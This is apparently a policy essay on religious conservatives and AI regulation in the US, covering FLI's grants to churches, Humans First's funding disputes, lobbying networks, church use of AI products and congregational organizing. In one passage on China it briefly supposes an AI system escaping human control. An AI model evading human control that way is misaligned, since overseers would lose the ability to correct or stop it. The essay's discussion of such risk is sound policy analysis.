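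Secular foundations also paid for religious work on climate. But they wanted Republican votes for a particular bill, while FLI bars its religious grantees from spending its money on lobbying. FLI also puts more into teaching. The 2006 climate campaign spent $500,000 on its launch advertisements alone, a third of what FLI offered for its whole program.

Opponents can still say that FLI is using the churches, and they have some evidence. FLI requires applicants to propose moral "red lines" for AI. Applicants choose the lines themselves, but FLI offers the Rodriguez and Moore letter as an example, without mentioning there that it had helped publicize the letter. Applicants could easily guess which red line FLI would like.

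The winning projects suggest that FLI's influence has limits. According to FLI's summaries, the Gospel Coalition will teach theologically sound use of AI, and Wheaton will write a curriculum for pastors on the spiritual and psychological dangers of social AI. Neither summary mentions extinction. Southern Baptist leaders were already worried about AI in 2019, five years before the earliest of FLI's listed events with religious leaders, so secular money did not create religious concern about AI. More plausibly, it has shifted some leaders' attention from everyday harms toward superintelligence, though only those leaders could say how much.

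Humans First has already faced a similar charge. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, with early funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In March 2026 it held a meeting in a New York church hall for people on the left and right. A month later it relaunched as a conservative group under Amy Kremer, an organizer of the rally near the White House on January 6, 2021. One critic compared the relaunch to changing "the wrapper on a product." Kremer replied that the group had become independent before she joined, and said of Moskovitz, "we have not taken any money from him."

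Both accounts may be accurate. Reporters will find out who the funders are, so a pastor who accepts FLI's help should tell the congregation about it first.

### Whether the coalitions could survive a fight

The 2006 climate statement failed politically because its signers had no base that would fight for them, did not defend one another, and threatened the interests of powerful Republican allies. The AI coalitions look better placed to avoid the third problem than the first two.

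The Faith Family Technology network is the best-organized group of religious conservatives working on AI policy. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies and Brad Littlejohn run the network, which brings together policy writers, technologists, academics and religious leaders every week. According to Chow, its members wrote and circulated letters against preemption, worked behind the scenes with the team at Bannon's *War Room* podcast, and helped shape a Senate bill on AI companions. In September 2026, Toscano's institute joined AI safety groups in asking the Senate for mandatory safety standards and independent audits.

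This is skillful work, but it mostly consists of bringing people together. The podcast's large audience will follow Bannon rather than the churches. Daniel Schiff, a policy scientist at Purdue University, told WCBM that the coalition around Humans First has money, works within states and "can talk to church groups." If it does talk to them, it could become the organized base that the climate campaign lacked. Senate staff could say whether that has happened, since they know how many churchgoers called them before a vote.

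It is also hard to know whether the leaders would defend one another, because nobody seems to have attacked a religious signer as James Dobson attacked Richard Cizik. The coalitions rely heavily on a few people. Kim signed both preemption letters, the Rome statement and the declaration, and Johnnie Moore signed three of the statements in the table. Kim endorsed the declaration as an individual, and the declaration's list of organizations does not include his association. The association can therefore still distance itself from a ban on superintelligence, much as it stayed out of the 2006 climate statement. But Kim is the association's president, so he is harder to isolate than Cizik, who was a vice president.

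Republican allies in the technology industry would bear most of the cost of strict AI limits. A rule that delayed a powerful system by six months could cost its developer billions of dollars. Ordinary churchgoers would not see this cost on their monthly bills, whereas they would have seen the cost of a limit on carbon emissions. Republicans are also more divided over AI than they were over climate. Matsui cites a Gallup survey in which 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. Pastors who call for AI testing have an ally in Steve Bannon, whereas those who called for a carbon cap in 2006 had few allies on the right.

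### The split with the administration

Littlejohn told Chow that more and more conservative Christians realize they disagree with the administration's push to speed up AI. Axios reported in May 2026 that the prevailing view inside the White House was that America would win the AI race by regulating lightly and striking down most state AI laws.

Technology executives won the next dispute over AI policy. On May 21, three days after Humans First published its letter, Trump canceled the signing of an order that asked only for voluntary controls on powerful AI models, according to The Standard's *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributes his change of mind to the industry and reports that many religious Christians see AI as a false god.

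But by late July the administration had spent two months restricting individual systems with few published rules, as Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of one of its own. In September the White House and leading companies agreed on voluntary commitments, which by December included hiring outside auditors. Humans First had asked for mandatory testing and government approval, so its signers have got part of what they wanted, though companies can abandon these commitments. There is no good evidence that the religious signers caused the change, and the AI incidents of that summer probably mattered more.

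### Churches as customers, and the argument about China

Many churches have a practical reason not to fight the AI industry: they use its products. Lifeway Christian Resources, a Southern Baptist publisher, led the June 2026 statement on AI in ministry. A church that depends on AI to translate sermons or answer messages may welcome advice on using it well and be less interested in slowing it down.

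Christian technology companies add to this pull. Gloo, a Colorado company, sells software and AI tools to churches and researches churches with Barna. Pat Gelsinger, the former chief executive of Intel, helps lead it. Gloo wants AI that respects Christian values, but it earns more when churches use more AI. Gloo could still support limits on AI. Matthew Harvey Sanders, who sells a Catholic chatbot, thinks a slowdown is overdue.

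AI companies have also sought out religious leaders. Microsoft and IBM signed the Vatican-backed Rome Call for AI Ethics in 2020, Microsoft's adviser on religious freedom sat on the FLI panel with Moore and Tegmark, and Christopher Olah of Anthropic helped Pope Leo present his encyclical. Clergy can point out things engineers might miss, and may get a product changed. But they may also become reluctant to criticize companies that listen to them politely. Asking for something specific in return, such as published safety test results, could help guard against this.

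The argument about China has probably done more to restrain religious leaders than customers or meetings have, since Rodriguez and Moore accepted it in the same letter that warned of uncontrollable machines. It is a serious argument for Christians, because an American who worries about persecuted Chinese churches has good reason not to want Beijing to have the most powerful AI. Kristine Torjesen of the Christian science organization BioLogos, who signed the Rome statement, warned that governments use facial recognition to find and arrest religious minorities.

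However, an AI system that escapes human control is dangerous whichever country built it. Fortune reports that some experts therefore propose a deal like those on nuclear weapons, in which each country accepts limits and checks that the other complies. Rodriguez and Moore could support such a deal without wanting America to lose. It would be hard to negotiate, but a church that asked for it would have a stronger case than one that asked America to stop alone.

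No religious group seems to have formed to oppose limits on AI, as the Cornwall Alliance did to oppose climate policy. Peter Thiel argues against AI limits on theological grounds, but no church movement backs him, and critics of Humans First have attacked its funding rather than its theology. Perhaps religious conservatives agree more about AI than about climate. But the industry has also hardly needed a religious ally, since it got the May order canceled without help from pastors. If Congress came close to passing binding limits on AI, someone would probably start a group like the Cornwall Alliance.

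### What a congregation can do

A church can reduce carbon emissions slightly by putting solar panels on its roof, but giving up chatbots would do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic AI risk, because the danger comes from a few companies building the most powerful systems.

Individuals can still refuse to use AI as a matter of conscience. Erin Maus, a Unitarian Universalist software engineer in North Carolina, won a religious exemption from using it at work in May 2026 (Gil, 2026, *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions*). Maus objected on environmental and ethical grounds and now writes code by hand. Refusals like this may start conversations, but an employer can exempt workers one at a time without changing anything else.

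A congregation has more influence over legislators. State lawmakers represent fewer people than members of Congress, and they can still pass AI laws because attempts to override them have failed so far. Fran Pavley recalled that a single pastor's call helped win a deciding vote on California's emissions law. Churches could ask for independent testing of powerful systems, or for legal protection for employees who report dangers.

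Congregation members must understand AI before they can act on it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative* (2025) describes an FLI-supported project to write courses, discussion guides and short videos for congregations. The project began with nondenominational evangelical churches in Southern California and mosques around San Francisco and Seattle. It also planned a website listing chances to comment on proposed rules, which would give people something to do after their discussion group ends.

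Data centers, the buildings full of computers that AI companies rely on, may be the closest match to the coal plants that Georgia churches helped to stop. They are local and visible, and many Americans already oppose having one nearby. A campaign against one could teach churchgoers to organize. But the company could build somewhere else, and most neighbors care about electricity prices or noise, not AI risk. Stopping one data center would do very little to reduce catastrophic AI risk, and organizers would need to be honest about that.

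### Slow organizing and short timelines

Jim Ball estimates that preparing for a policy fight takes three to five years, so religious groups that started with FLI's May 2026 grants would be ready between 2029 and 2031. If the AI insiders who fear extinction by the end of the decade are right, these groups might not be ready until it is too late.

Even teaching materials take time to produce. When the Institute for Security and Technology announced its project in October 2025, one of its staff called the next two years critical. The institute's *Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together* lists November 2026 as the planned publication date for the curriculum, so more than half of those two years would have passed before most churches could use it.

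AI campaigners may need less time than Ball did, because many churchgoers are already uneasy about AI and the parties have not yet divided over it. The preemption fights showed that coalitions can gather signatures within weeks when Congress is about to act. Letters and calls from existing networks are about all that religious groups can contribute if a catastrophe is two years away, but if it is ten years away, trained supporters in several thousand churches would be worth far more than another letter. Nobody knows which timeline is right, so it makes sense to fund both kinds of work.

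Under its grant rules, FLI gives priority to projects that can show an impact within a year, and it initially pays for only one year of longer projects. That is understandable for a funder that thinks time is short. But Ball's funders were impatient too, and a pastor who spends a year building a group of volunteers may have little to report when the grant is up for renewal.
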